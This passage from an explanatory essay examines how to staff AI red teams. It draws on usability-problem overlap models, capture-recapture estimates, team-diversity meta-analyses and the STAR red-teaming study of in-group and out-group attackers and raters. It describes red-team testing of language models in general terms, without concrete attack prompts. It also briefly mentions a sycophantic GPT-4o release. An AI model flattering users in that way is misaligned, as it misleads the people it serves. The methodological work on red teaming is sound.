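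The 0.31 comes from Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. They fitted a simple curve to eleven usability studies, in which N is the total number of problems and λ is the average chance that one evaluator or test user reveals a given problem:

problems found by i people = N × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

The average λ was 0.31, so one person reveals 31% of the problems, two reveal 52% and five reveal 84%. The curve is the multiplication model with every p set to the same number. It fitted most of the data well, although λ varied widely between studies and was only 0.12 for a large office suite.

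Sauro's median overlap of 27% is higher than the 18% expected by chance from identical evaluators. This fits the idea that some problems are easy for everyone to find, as does the small positive correlation that Nielsen and Landauer saw between the problems different people found. The comparison of the two percentages is rough because they come from different collections of studies.

Evaluators' success was partly skill, whereas the best agents in the Hong and Page simulation were mostly lucky. Nielsen and Landauer cite a correlation of 0.57 between the numbers of problems that the same people found in two different interfaces, so the result in one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, reports that usability specialists found more problems than non-specialists, and that specialists who also knew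 the kind of interface found even more.

The evaluator effect is a good reason to use several people, but it is not evidence that they should come from different backgrounds, because several similar people would also find different problems. To learn whether background matters, a developer has to check whether dissimilar testers overlap less than similar ones. In the example with kinds X and Y, agreement is about 28% for two X specialists, 18% for two generalists and 9% for one specialist of each kind.

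### Measuring overlap on a real red team

A developer can compare teams by plotting the number of distinct failures they find against effort. Every tester gets the same time or number of attempts, and someone who doesn't know which tester wrote each report sorts the reports into distinct failures. The developer then counts how many distinct failures one tester finds on average, how many two find together, and so on. Teams of similar testers get one curve and mixed teams get another.

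If a curve is based on only one ordering of testers, an unusually good tester who happens to come first would distort it. Nielsen and Landauer therefore recommend averaging over many combinations, so that the figure for two testers is the average over all pairs. The first point on the curve then reflects individual skill, and later points also reflect overlap. In the worked example, all three curves start at 30 and separate at the second tester.

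If the curve is still rising, there are more problems to find. In the office suite study, 15 test users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which only one user encountered. The estimated total from Nielsen and Landauer's model was 166.

These counts depend on how finely someone sorts the reports, and coarse sorting also makes testers appear to overlap more. Sauro found that only one of the studies he reviewed defined when two descriptions counted as the same problem.

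Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many failures nobody has found. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a later catch carries the mark. Now suppose that one tester finds 30 failures and another finds 25, with 10 in common. The second tester found 10 of the first tester's 30, or one third. If that tester also found about one third of all the failures, the total is 3 × 25 = 75. The general formula is:

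estimated total = (found by one tester) × (found by the other) ÷ (found by both) = 30 × 25 ÷ 10 = 75

Together the testers found 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 different failures, which leaves 30 of the estimated 75 unseen. Nielsen and Landauer's curve gives a total of about 76 from the same numbers. Estimates from so few people are very rough. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, estimates from four people had a standard deviation of 21% of the number of problems observed, which fell to 5% with ten people.

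The formula assumes that a failure found by one tester is as likely as any other failure to be found by the second. Testers chosen to be different violate this assumption because they look in different places. They share few finds, and since the formula divides by the number of shared finds, the estimate comes out too high. Easy failures make the estimate too low, because both testers find them and the larger overlap makes the hard failures seem equally easy to find.

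The errors can be large. There are 100 failures in the worked example, and the average results give these estimates:

| Pair | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two X specialists | 13 | 69 | 22 | 53 |
| Two generalists | 9 | 100 | 49 | 49 |
| One X and one Y specialist | 5 | 180 | 125 | 45 |

Capture-recapture's estimate of missed failures is lowest for the pair that missed the most and highest for the pair that missed the least. A developer that used it to decide when to stop testing would stop too early with a uniform team and too late with a mixed one.

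Estimating each kind of failure separately can help. Among the 50 X failures, the X specialist finds 25 on average, the Y specialist finds 5, and their finds overlap by 2.5. The estimate is 25 × 5 ÷ 2.5 = 50, which is correct. This works if the failures within each kind are about equally hard for at least one of the testers. Something similar happened in the railway experiment, where the covariance between checking and testing almost vanished once Littlewood and colleagues sorted the faults into two types. But an overlap of two or three failures is too small for a precise estimate, so a real team would need more testers or more time.

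Sorting by kind also requires the developer to know the kinds in advance. If the model had ten more failures of kind Z, which no tester could recognise, the two generalists' results would still give an estimate of 100.

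## What meta-analyses say about diverse teams and performance

Management researchers began comparing diverse and uniform work teams decades before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. A red team is a work team, so a developer who favors diverse red teams might hope to find support in this research.

In *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports and found that more diverse teams did better on average, but by so little that it hardly matters in practice. Their meta-analysis is more than four times as large as any of the eleven earlier ones they list, and they searched in 13 languages. It is also a registered report, meaning a journal accepted their plan before they began collecting data systematically, so they couldn't easily switch to a method that gave a more striking answer.

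### How a study gets its correlation

In a typical study, researchers give each team a diversity score and a performance score, then check whether the two rise together. The most common diversity score is the Blau index, which is 1 minus the sum of each category's squared share of the team. A team of four engineers scores 1 − 1² = 0, two engineers and two lawyers score 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and four people from four professions score 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75.

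Performance can mean a company's profits, a sports team's share of wins or a supervisor's rating. Wallrich and colleagues included only results for whole teams. They left out studies that measured only outcomes such as members' satisfaction, most studies of students, and studies with a median team size below 3 or above 25.

The teams that remain are not much like red teams. Nearly half of the studies (48%) concern management teams, mostly top executives, whom researchers could judge by how their company did. Of the results on demographic diversity, 38% concern gender, 35% age, and only 9% race or ethnicity. Wallrich and colleagues did not plan to code native language. The evidence is therefore much better on executives of different ages than on teams whose members belong to several ethnic groups or speak several languages.

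### Small averages and large variation

| Kind of diversity | Correlations | Average r | 95% confidence interval | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2,638 | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 | 0.06% |
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | 0.02% |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | 0.04% |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | 0.18% |

All four averages differ significantly from zero, but with this many results even a trivial relationship can be significant. Wallrich and colleagues therefore decided in advance that a correlation weaker than 0.1, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, was too small to matter. They then tested each average against that threshold, and all four were weaker.

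Job-related diversity is the type of diversity most strongly related to performance, but it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team from the more diverse half of a sample has about a 51% chance of being in the better-performing half.

Results vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.167 and 0.215. This range, called a credibility interval, shows how much the relationship itself differs from case to case, while the confidence intervals in the table show how precisely they estimated the average. The 51% chance would become about 57% at the top of the range and about 45% at the bottom. They also cite two conflicting studies of ethnic diversity in US federal agencies, one linking it with better performance and the other with worse.

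Only 1.7% of the variation was between samples of teams, and 91.7% was between different results from the same sample. The results therefore seem to depend more on which trait and outcome researchers measure than on which teams they study.

No trait had an average correlation with team performance as high as 0.1. Differences in degree subject, job function, nationality, gender and tenure had small positive correlations. The averages for age, ethnicity, level of education and values did not differ significantly from zero. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that people with different degrees, functions and nationalities bring different knowledge, while the other traits have more to do with social identity. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and admit that gender and tenure don't quite fit it. If they are right, diversity helps a team mainly when its members know different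 things, as advocates of lived experience and advocates of specialists would both expect.

The average for demographic diversity may also be too high, because researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished. Published studies contained only about 32% of the significant negative correlations that Wallrich and colleagues' model predicted, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 73%. Wallrich and colleagues think this has a limited effect on the average, because most correlations in the literature are not significant in either direction. They also found stronger relationships in papers with a hypothesis about diversity than in papers that recorded it only as a background variable, so someone who reads only the papers about diversity will probably be too optimistic.

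Almost all of this evidence is correlational, so diversity could be a result of good performance. A successful company, for example, might find it easier to attract a varied group of managers. Experiments are rare and mostly use rather artificial laboratory settings, though their results did not differ significantly from those of the other studies. Wallrich and colleagues argue that the small correlations are still informative, because a strong causal effect would normally produce a strong correlation.

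### Earlier results and biased raters

Earlier meta-analyses seemed to show that job-related diversity helps teams, while demographic diversity has no effect or hurts them. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) found a positive relationship for job-related diversity and none for demographic diversity. Hülsheger, Anderson and Salgado (2009) also found a positive relationship for job-related diversity, but a negative one for demographic diversity. Bell and colleagues (2011) found that teams with members from several job functions did slightly better, while teams of mixed gender or ethnicity did slightly worse. Stahl and colleagues (2010) found that cultural diversity had no significant relationship with overall performance but a positive one with creativity.

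Van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg (2012), in *Defying conventional wisdom*, then questioned whether the contrast between the two kinds of diversity was real. The table shows their averages alongside the others. Only some of these researchers corrected for measurement error, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Meta-analysis | Size | Demographic or cultural diversity | Job-related diversity |
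|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and Horwitz | 78 correlations | Not significant | 0.10 |
| Hülsheger and colleagues | 23 correlations | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| Stahl and colleagues | 108 studies | −0.02 with performance (not significant), 0.16 with creativity | Not studied |
| Bell and colleagues | 323 correlations | Gender −0.06, ethnicity −0.11 | Function 0.10 |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | 612 correlations | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.05 |
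| Wallrich and colleagues | 2,638 correlations | 0.014 | 0.042 |

Van Dijk and colleagues suspected that the people who rate the teams are biased. Van Dijk (2013) gives two reasons in *Diversity, Status, and Performance*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter based on the study. Supervisors often underrate women and members of ethnic minorities, and a more diverse team usually has more of them, so the prejudice may lower the whole team's rating. Many companies have also come to believe in cross-departmental teams, and managers who share that belief may rate those teams too generously. A count of ideas or a sales figure is less open to either bias, because whoever records it seldom needs to know who is on the team.

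The results partly support this. The average correlation between demographic diversity and performance was −0.05 when people rated the teams and −0.01 on objective measures. The gap was much wider for ethnicity alone, at −0.14 for ratings and −0.01 for objective measures. For job-related diversity, the averages were 0.04 and 0.02, too close to show much. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore have better evidence that raters mark down demographically diverse teams than that they favour teams with job-related diversity.

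Wallrich and colleagues repeated the comparison with more data. When they kept only the 1,547 correlations with objective measures, demographic and job-related diversity had the same average, 0.025, so the contrast between "good" job-related and "bad" demographic diversity disappeared. Rated and objective results differed significantly for both kinds of diversity. After the researchers allowed for other features of the studies, the source of the rating still made a difference only for job-related diversity.

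Bias may not explain the whole difference. Researchers can count how much a team produces, but they usually need a judge to say how creative it was, so ratings and objective measures often cover different kinds of performance. Hülsheger and colleagues' results also suggest a different bias. Teams with more job-related diversity did better according to outside raters and objective measures, but not according to their own members. One possible reason, which Wallrich and colleagues mention, is that members of a diverse team notice the friction and underestimate what they achieve.

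Similar biases could affect a comparison of red teams. If graders know who submitted each finding, they may score some testers' reports too harshly and others too generously. A manager's impression of how well a diverse team did is therefore much weaker evidence than a blind count of distinct failures.

### Work that needs new ideas

Red teaming is more like research than routine production, so the averages for all teams may understate how much diversity helps red teams. Wallrich and colleagues expected diversity to help more with complex work because it relies more on members' knowledge. They classed a task as highly complex if it required postgraduate education or extensive professional expertise, which put professional sport in the same category as scientific work.

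Job-related and cognitive diversity correlated more positively with performance when tasks were complex, but demographic diversity did not. Even on complex tasks, the average correlations were below 0.1. The pattern weakened when Wallrich and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, leaving only a marginal result for cognitive diversity.

Results were similar for creative work. The average correlation was 0.056 when researchers measured creativity or innovation, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes. This advantage appeared for cognitive and job-related diversity but not for demographic diversity. The correlation averaged 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams, a difference that came mainly from job-related diversity.

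A correlation of 0.058 accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in performance. The correlation of 0.16 that Stahl and colleagues found between cultural diversity and creativity would account for about 2.6%, but that estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.32. A developer could cite these figures as weak support for mixing professions on a red team, but they give less support for mixing ages or genders on the grounds that red teaming is creative work.

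Wallrich and colleagues also tried to separate tasks that call for many different ideas, as red teaming does, from tasks that call for a single best one. They found no significant difference between the two in how diversity related to performance. There was reason to expect diversity to help more when a team needs many ideas, because a team that has to settle on one, such as a management team choosing a strategy, may struggle to agree if its members have different values.

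That test was weak because only 268 of the 2,638 correlations came from studies that made clear what kind of success they were measuring, and some of those 268 involved simple production tasks. In many of the other studies, someone had rated a team's "creativity" without saying whether it meant having many ideas or one good idea.

### What a near-zero average means for coverage

These studies mostly measured a team's overall output, while coverage depends on how many different failures its members find between them, and either can change without the other. In the earlier example with kinds X and Y, two X specialists would together file 60 reports on average, as would a pair with one specialist of each kind. Scoring the pairs by their number of valid reports would show no relationship between diversity and performance, even though the mixed pair would find more distinct failures (55 against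 47).

Performance can also improve while coverage stays the same. Suppose a red team replaces an engineer with a former journalist who finds the same failures but describes them so clearly that developers fix them sooner. A manager would be right to rate the new team higher. So even if Wallrich and colleagues had found a large positive correlation, it would not have shown that diverse red teams find more failures.

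Diversity could improve coverage more than this research suggests, partly because most of the teams studied had to work together. People who differ may bring more knowledge but cooperate less easily. In a 2021 meta-analysis that Wallrich and colleagues summarise, Triana and colleagues found that differences in personality, values and culture had a correlation of 0.14 with conflict and −0.01 with performance. Wallrich and colleagues suspect that the gains and losses roughly balance on average. Testers who work alone and pool their findings avoid most of the conflict, so they could keep the gains with fewer of the losses. A problem that only one tester finds also counts towards coverage, whereas a management team might outvote the one member who was right.

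The way researchers score diversity may also hide a benefit. Two engineers and two lawyers get a Blau index of 0.5 whether they are testing a legal chatbot or a game. The index doesn't measure whether the lawyers can find failures in that product that the engineers miss, which is what determines the team's coverage. Wallrich and colleagues also criticize most such scores for treating all categories as equally far apart, so that a German counts as no closer to a French colleague than to a Chinese one. An average over many studies therefore includes many differences that are irrelevant to the task alongside the relevant ones.

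A developer who recruits a nurse to test medical advice has chosen a difference that is likely to matter, and might do much better than the average. These researchers' results give little reason to expect a gain from simply mixing ages and nationalities, which is roughly what they measured.

Straight-line correlations can also miss a benefit that comes mostly from the first person with a given skill or background. For example, a team's first reader of Yoruba may add far more than its fourth. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports in the meta-analysis tested for a curved relationship. Many of those found that moderate diversity was best, but only one correctly checked whether performance fell at high levels of diversity or just stopped rising.

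Company profits are an especially indirect measure of a team's performance because they also depend on markets, competitors and thousands of employees. Even a useful mix of executives might have little effect on them. The average correlation with diversity was 0.011 for companies' financial results and 0.033 for other outcomes.

These points explain how diverse red teams could have better coverage without the meta-analyses showing it, but they aren't evidence that diverse teams do have better coverage. Testers from six countries might all copy their attacks from the same websites and find the same failures. Testers who work separately also can't follow up each other's half-formed suspicions. If the small advantage of diverse research teams comes from members combining their ideas, testers who work alone wouldn't get it.

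The meta-analyses undermine one common argument for diverse red teams, that diverse teams generally perform better and so a diverse red team should find more failures. On average, diverse teams perform barely better, and the advantage is even smaller for demographic diversity. Diverse red teams could still find more failures for other reasons, but showing this would require evidence about the failures that testers find.

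The results apply more directly to red teams that sit together, discuss what they have seen and agree on a list of failures to report. Such a team faces the same disagreements as other work teams, and its members can talk one another out of a correct finding. The lower end of the range that Wallrich and colleagues estimated is −0.167, so diversity may sometimes make these red teams worse. Researchers disagree about how strongly conditions such as the members' dependence on one another affect the outcome. Joshi and Roh, in *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*, found larger effects once they took a team's circumstances into account, while Wallrich and colleagues found no significant difference between teams whose members depended heavily on one another and other teams.

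## When working together helps or harms a diverse team

Suppose a nurse and a security engineer test a medical chatbot together. The nurse mentions that patients often confuse two drugs with similar names, and the engineer thinks of a way to make the chatbot confuse them too. Neither would have found the failure alone. On another team, the nurse mentions the same two drugs, but the three engineers keep talking about prompt injection, and by the afternoon the nurse has stopped making suggestions.

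Van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan (2004), in *Work group diversity and group performance*, explain both the benefits and the harms of diversity with a single theory, the categorization-elaboration model. Elaboration means that members exchange what they know, think it through and combine it. Categorization means that they sort one another into "us" and "them". Researchers had tended to link differences in profession or education with elaboration and differences in age, gender or ethnicity with categorization, but in this model any difference can start either process. Categorization does little harm unless members distrust or look down on the other group, in which case they stop listening to it and the exchange of information breaks down.

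### Does diversity start either process?

Wallrich and colleagues suspect that gains and losses roughly balance in diverse teams. If so, the model implies that the gains come from elaboration and the losses from categorization. In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues examined both processes with 406 effects from 38,304 teams. Demographically diverse teams showed more categorization, but the data did not support a link between demographic diversity and elaboration.

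Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, found almost no link between diversity and either categorization or elaboration. They combined 218 studies covering six kinds of diversity, including job function, education, gender, age and ethnicity. The correlations with categorization ran from −0.04 to 0.06, and those with elaboration from −0.08 to 0.04. When they fitted the whole model at once, only one of the twelve links from diversity to the two processes was significant, and it ran in the opposite direction to the one expected: ethnically diverse teams exchanged slightly less information. On these results, diversity was not producing a gain through elaboration that a loss through categorization then cancelled out.

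How a team worked was much more strongly related to its performance than who was on it. Elaboration had a correlation of 0.34 with performance ratings and 0.27 with objective performance, while categorization had correlations of −0.27 and −0.30. The two processes had a correlation of −0.58 with each other, so each accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, since team members often answered the questions about both processes.

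Reineke and colleagues had only 7 to 19 studies for each link between a kind of diversity and a process, and most of those studies measured categorization indirectly, through low cohesion or commitment, so they could easily have missed a small effect like the one Traylor and colleagues found. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 studies. Researchers often cited the model's central idea, that social tension disrupts the exchange of information, but their concepts and measurements often didn't match it, so the idea has been tested less than its popularity suggests.

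Neither meta-analysis gives a developer reason to expect that varied testers will share what they know just because they sit in the same room.

### Differences that line up

A red team might have two nurses and two engineers, with two members from Kenya and two from the United States. If both nurses are Kenyan, profession and nationality divide the team along the same line. If each country supplies one nurse and one engineer, the divisions cross, and each member shares a profession or nationality with two of the other three. The Blau index is 0.5 for profession and 0.5 for nationality in both cases, so the usual diversity scores don't show the difference.

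Researchers call the first kind of dividing line a faultline. A faultline is active when members think of themselves as two camps and dormant when they don't.

*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011) reported a widely known estimate that faultlines lowered team performance. Thatcher and Patel retracted the paper after discovering errors that they believed might affect its conclusions, as Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing* recounts. With two colleagues, they later published a larger analysis of 168 studies and 24,953 teams. That paper, *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), found no direct link between dormant faultlines and performance. Teams with dormant faultlines were more likely to develop active ones, especially when those dormant faultlines were demographic, and the harm came through the active ones. After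 the researchers controlled for activation, dormant faultlines had a positive effect on elaboration.

This fits the categorization-elaboration model better than the results on diversity in general do, because the same mix of people can help or harm depending on whether the team splits. However, dormant faultlines lack a direct link to performance only on average. They were associated with worse performance in teams other than boards and top management, and red teams fall into that category.

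Some faultlines may be useful. Zhang and Chen (2023), in *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance through Subgroup Formation*, analysed 96 articles and found that members worked together better when the faultline was visible and related to the task, such as one based on education or work experience. Faultlines based on age, gender, nationality, personality or values had the opposite effect. A developer that wants both nurses and engineers might therefore avoid hiring all the nurses in one country and all the engineers in another. Hiring both professions in each country would also make it easier to learn whether profession or country explains a finding.

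### Talking about what everyone already knows

Members of a team can get along well and still never mention what only one of them knows. Suppose three testers have one afternoon to test either privacy or medical advice. All three know the same two reasons to test privacy, and each also knows a different reason to test medical advice. Together they have three reasons for medical advice and two for privacy, but each arrives knowing two for privacy and one for medical advice, so they may agree on privacy within a minute.

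Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of it. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, by about two standard deviations. They were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had all the information.

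Probability explains part of the gap. If each of five members has a 30% chance of bringing up any fact they know, a fact known to all five comes up 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time.

Across 72 studies with 4,795 groups, *Information Sharing And Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) found that teams that shared more information performed better under every condition it compared. But teams shared less when their members were more different and when the information was more widely spread among them, which is when sharing can help most.

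Writing instead of talking might help. Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) found across 94 studies that teams working through computers shared more of the information that only one member had, though they were less open in general. Lu and colleagues, however, found that the medium made no difference to how much of this information teams shared.

### Conflict

People who favour diverse teams often argue that disagreement keeps a team from settling too quickly on a bad answer. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, tested this with 268 samples of teams and sorted conflicts by four things members might fight about.

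| What members disagree about | Average correlation with performance | Range of 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The task, such as whether an output is harmful | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Each other | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| How to organise the work | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Who ranks above whom | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

Disagreement about the task, which was expected to help teams, has a slightly negative correlation with team performance on average. The new estimate is −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation, while earlier meta-analyses found −0.23 in 2003 and about zero in 2012. The range around the new estimate is so wide that such disagreement probably helps some teams and badly hurts others. It did more harm in samples where it tended to accompany personal conflict. On a red team, an argument about whether an output is offensive could easily turn into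 one about whether a colleague is oversensitive.

In some of these correlations, poor performance may be causing the conflict, since a failing team has more to quarrel about. The link between task disagreement and performance was weaker when researchers measured them at different times.

Disputes over rank had the worst average, and faultlines may help cause them. *Structuring reality through the faultlines lens*, a 2019 paper, describes how members of a split team compare the two subgroups, come to see the team's hierarchy as unclear or unfair, and then fight over it.

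### Dependence, time and national culture

Joshi and Roh found that differences in gender, age and ethnicity did more harm in long-standing teams and in teams whose members depended heavily on one another. Gender and ethnic diversity also did more harm in settings that one demographic group dominated. The average correlation with team performance was −0.03 for differences in gender, age and ethnicity and 0.04 for differences in education, function and tenure. The effects doubled or tripled in size once Joshi and Roh took the setting into account, but even a correlation of 0.12, triple the larger average, accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in performance.

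Wallrich and colleagues, with more than twenty times as many correlations, found that neither mutual dependence nor time together made a substantial difference. Their evidence on work teams is stronger, but it doesn't show that separating testers would make no difference. Even loosely connected work teams have some team process, while testers who never speak to each other have none.

The results on the effects of time may conflict because those effects depend on the type of faultline. Zhang and Chen found that as members spent more time together, visible faultlines had weaker effects, while faultlines based on values or personality had stronger ones. Red-team exercises are often short, so if this pattern holds for them, testers would react mostly to visible differences, and those reactions would have little time to fade.

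Culture also seems to matter. Wallrich and colleagues found that diversity had a more positive relationship with performance in countries low in both collectivism (putting more weight on the group and its harmony) and power distance (accepting large differences in rank). This may be because people with unusual knowledge are more willing to contradict others there. Yuan and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Task and personal conflict did less harm in individualistic countries, but power distance made no difference. But an earlier Chinese-language meta-analysis by Wei and colleagues (2015), summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, found a more positive link in Eastern countries than in Western ones. These are all comparisons between countries, so they can't predict whether a particular tester will speak up.

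### Brainstorming alone and together

Brainstorming resembles red teaming more than most office work does, because the aim is to produce many different ideas and nobody has to agree on one. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised it in the 1950s, thought that people produce about twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, psychologists count the ideas a group produces together, then compare that with the total from the same number of people working alone, after removing duplicates. This is almost exactly like comparing a red team that works together with testers who work separately.

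*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined 20 studies and found that talking groups produced fewer ideas, and fewer good ones, than people working alone. The loss grew with the size of the group.

One proposed cause is blocking, in which only one person can speak at a time and the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait. Members may also worry about looking foolish, or leave the effort to others. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) isolated blocking by putting people in separate rooms and making some wait for a light before they could speak. Having to wait sharply reduced the number of ideas. Mullen and colleagues thought social causes fitted the overall pattern better, partly because groups lost more when an experimenter was present.

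Later work found ways to recover some of the loss. DeRosa, Smith and Hantula (2007), in *The Medium Matters*, found that groups who typed their ideas into a shared system did better than groups who talked, and that large typing groups, but not small ones, beat people working alone. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, found that groups whose members first worked alone and then together produced more and better ideas than groups that worked together throughout, and were better at telling which ideas were good. Building on other people's ideas, which brainstorming manuals recommend, did not lead to more or better ideas.

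### Which red-team steps to do alone

None of this research used red teamers, so applying it to them is inference, and the answer probably differs from step to step.

**Choosing what to test.** Before any discussion, testers could each write down the failures they would look for and why. The team could then discuss the pooled list, starting with the items that only one person listed. This would avoid the hidden profile problem while keeping discussion, which is useful because a colleague may know why a strange suggestion matters or why it won't work. Testers could also set aside some time for an idea that the others rejected.

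The case for working alone is strong when the task is getting the model to fail. Suppose six testers have half an hour, and each attempt takes three minutes. They can make 10 attempts if they share one screen, or 60 if they each have their own. If each attempt has a 5% chance of triggering a particular failure, the team finds it 40% of the time with one screen and 95% of the time with six. To catch up, a team sharing a screen would have to make each attempt about five times as likely to work.

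Testers who work together might sometimes find failures that they would probably miss separately. Suppose finding a failure takes two steps. Someone has to notice a suspicious answer about a drug, and then someone has to press the model until the fault is plain. A nurse has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and a 10% chance at the second, and an engineer has the reverse. Each would find the failure alone 9% of the time, so if they work separately, the chance that at least one finds it is about 17%. If the nurse passes the suspicious answer to the engineer, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Pooling finished findings can't produce this gain, because usually neither tester has one to pool.

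The result on building from other people's ideas is a reason for doubt, but a half-found failure, unlike an idea, is something the next tester can check against the model. A shared log of near misses might give testers most of the benefit without a meeting. Opening the log only after a first round of separate work would reduce the risk that everyone rushes to the area of the first success.

When deciding what counts as a failure, raters could record their judgments separately and then discuss only the outputs on which they differ. A graduate of a regional Korean university, for example, could explain why a piece of friendly career advice repeats a stereotype. *STAR* does something similar in writing, by giving disputed ratings to another rater, who sees the earlier raters' reasons.

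A vote is riskier because it can reject a real failure that only one rater understands. Suppose one of five raters understands the failure and accepts it 90% of the time, while each of the others accepts it 20% of the time. A majority would approve it only 17% of the time. Requiring only one supporter would raise that to 96%, but it would also let in more harmless outputs. If each rater wrongly accepts a harmless output 10% of the time, that rule would accept 41% of them as failures, compared with about 1% under majority vote. Requiring two people who know the subject to agree would accept 81% of the real failures and 1% of the harmless outputs, provided that they judge independently and the developer can tell who knows the subject.

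A team lead who decides which findings reach the developer can undo the benefit of a diverse team when the findings are written up, because the lead may drop a failure they don't understand. The lead could instead pass on rejected findings in a separate list, naming the person who stood by each one. Testers who have only a vague impression that something is wrong may need to talk it over as well as fill in a form. If the testers who had vague doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had compared notes, they might have worked out what was wrong.

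## Whether a tester's own identity changes what is found

Testers who belong to the group an output is about might be better at getting the model to produce it, at recognising it as a failure, or at both. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested the two abilities separately and found a clear difference only in how people judged the outputs.

### The STAR experiment

In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, and 286 people rated the results. Most participants did both jobs, though nobody saw the same conversation twice. They were paid for their time, not for successful attacks, so they had no reason to rush.

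Each red teamer received a randomly generated assignment that named a rule to try to get the model to break. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the assignment also named a target group by race, gender or both, such as Black women. The researchers aimed for half of the attacks on each group to come from its members (the in-group) and half from other people (the out-group).

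Members of the target group normally rated these conversations too. To see whether raters' group membership mattered, the researchers also collected ratings from people outside the group. In-group raters alone judged 59% of the conversations, out-group raters alone judged 24%, and both judged 17%.

| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
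| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Ratings that found a breach, hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Ratings that found a breach, stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Ratings that found a breach, both rules | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if identity made no difference. Neither gap in attack success is significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05. Raters differed significantly only on hate speech and on the two rules combined.

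The out-group's combined rate is 39% in the paper's table, the figure used here, but 30% in its text. A combined rate should lie between the rates for the two rules, which were both 41%, so 30% is almost certainly a mistake and even 39% looks slightly low.

### What the attack results can show

Neither difference was statistically significant, but in-group testers could still have a modest advantage, though a very large one is unlikely. Based on the p-values, the true gap for breaking any rule could plausibly be between 1 point in the out-group's favour and 13 points in the in-group's. For the assigned rule, the range is from about 9 points in the out-group's favour to 3 points in the in-group's.

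It is also unclear how much of the 6-point gap for breaking any rule comes from the attacks themselves. Only the red teamers recorded breaches of rules other than the assigned one, so this figure probably relies on attackers judging their own conversations. If in-group attackers were more likely to see a breach, their success rate would be higher even if their attacks were no better.

The two groups could also have had similar success rates while finding different failures, so a mixed team might still have covered more than either group alone.

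The assignments also removed one of the main ways a tester's identity might matter, because the instructions supplied the target and testers didn't have to think of one. At DEF CON, Carlos Moreno chose to ask about William H. Murray, a subject that other testers would probably never have considered. STAR could not have measured that kind of advantage.

All participants lived in the United States, and the target groups were broad categories of race and gender. Most American adults know the common stereotypes about these groups whether or not they belong to them, so outsiders may have had nearly as many stereotypes to test as group members did. Outsiders would probably do worse with a prejudice they had never heard of.

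### What each group of raters noticed

The researchers read a sample of the raters' written reasons. In-group raters more often found a breach when the model referred to the group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype about it. Out-group raters more often found one when the user said something prejudiced and the model failed to object, even if it never endorsed the view. Out-group raters were also more likely to mention a refusal or disclaimer when they judged the model's behaviour acceptable.

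Advocates of lived experience would expect insiders to catch indirect references, but they might not expect outsiders to catch something else. If both patterns are real, each group flags some things the other misses, and a developer that used only in-group raters might lose some findings.

Every rater used a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained the choice in writing. If two raters' scores differed by at least two points, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and explained it. Arbitrators also belonged to the target group or had the relevant expertise, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

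Arbitrators rarely just sided with one rater. In one case, the model had told a user that "not all white women are racist". One rater thought the model shouldn't call anyone racist because of their race or gender. The arbitrator agreed with that principle but decided the model hadn't broken it, because it was acknowledging the user's experience while rejecting the generalisation.

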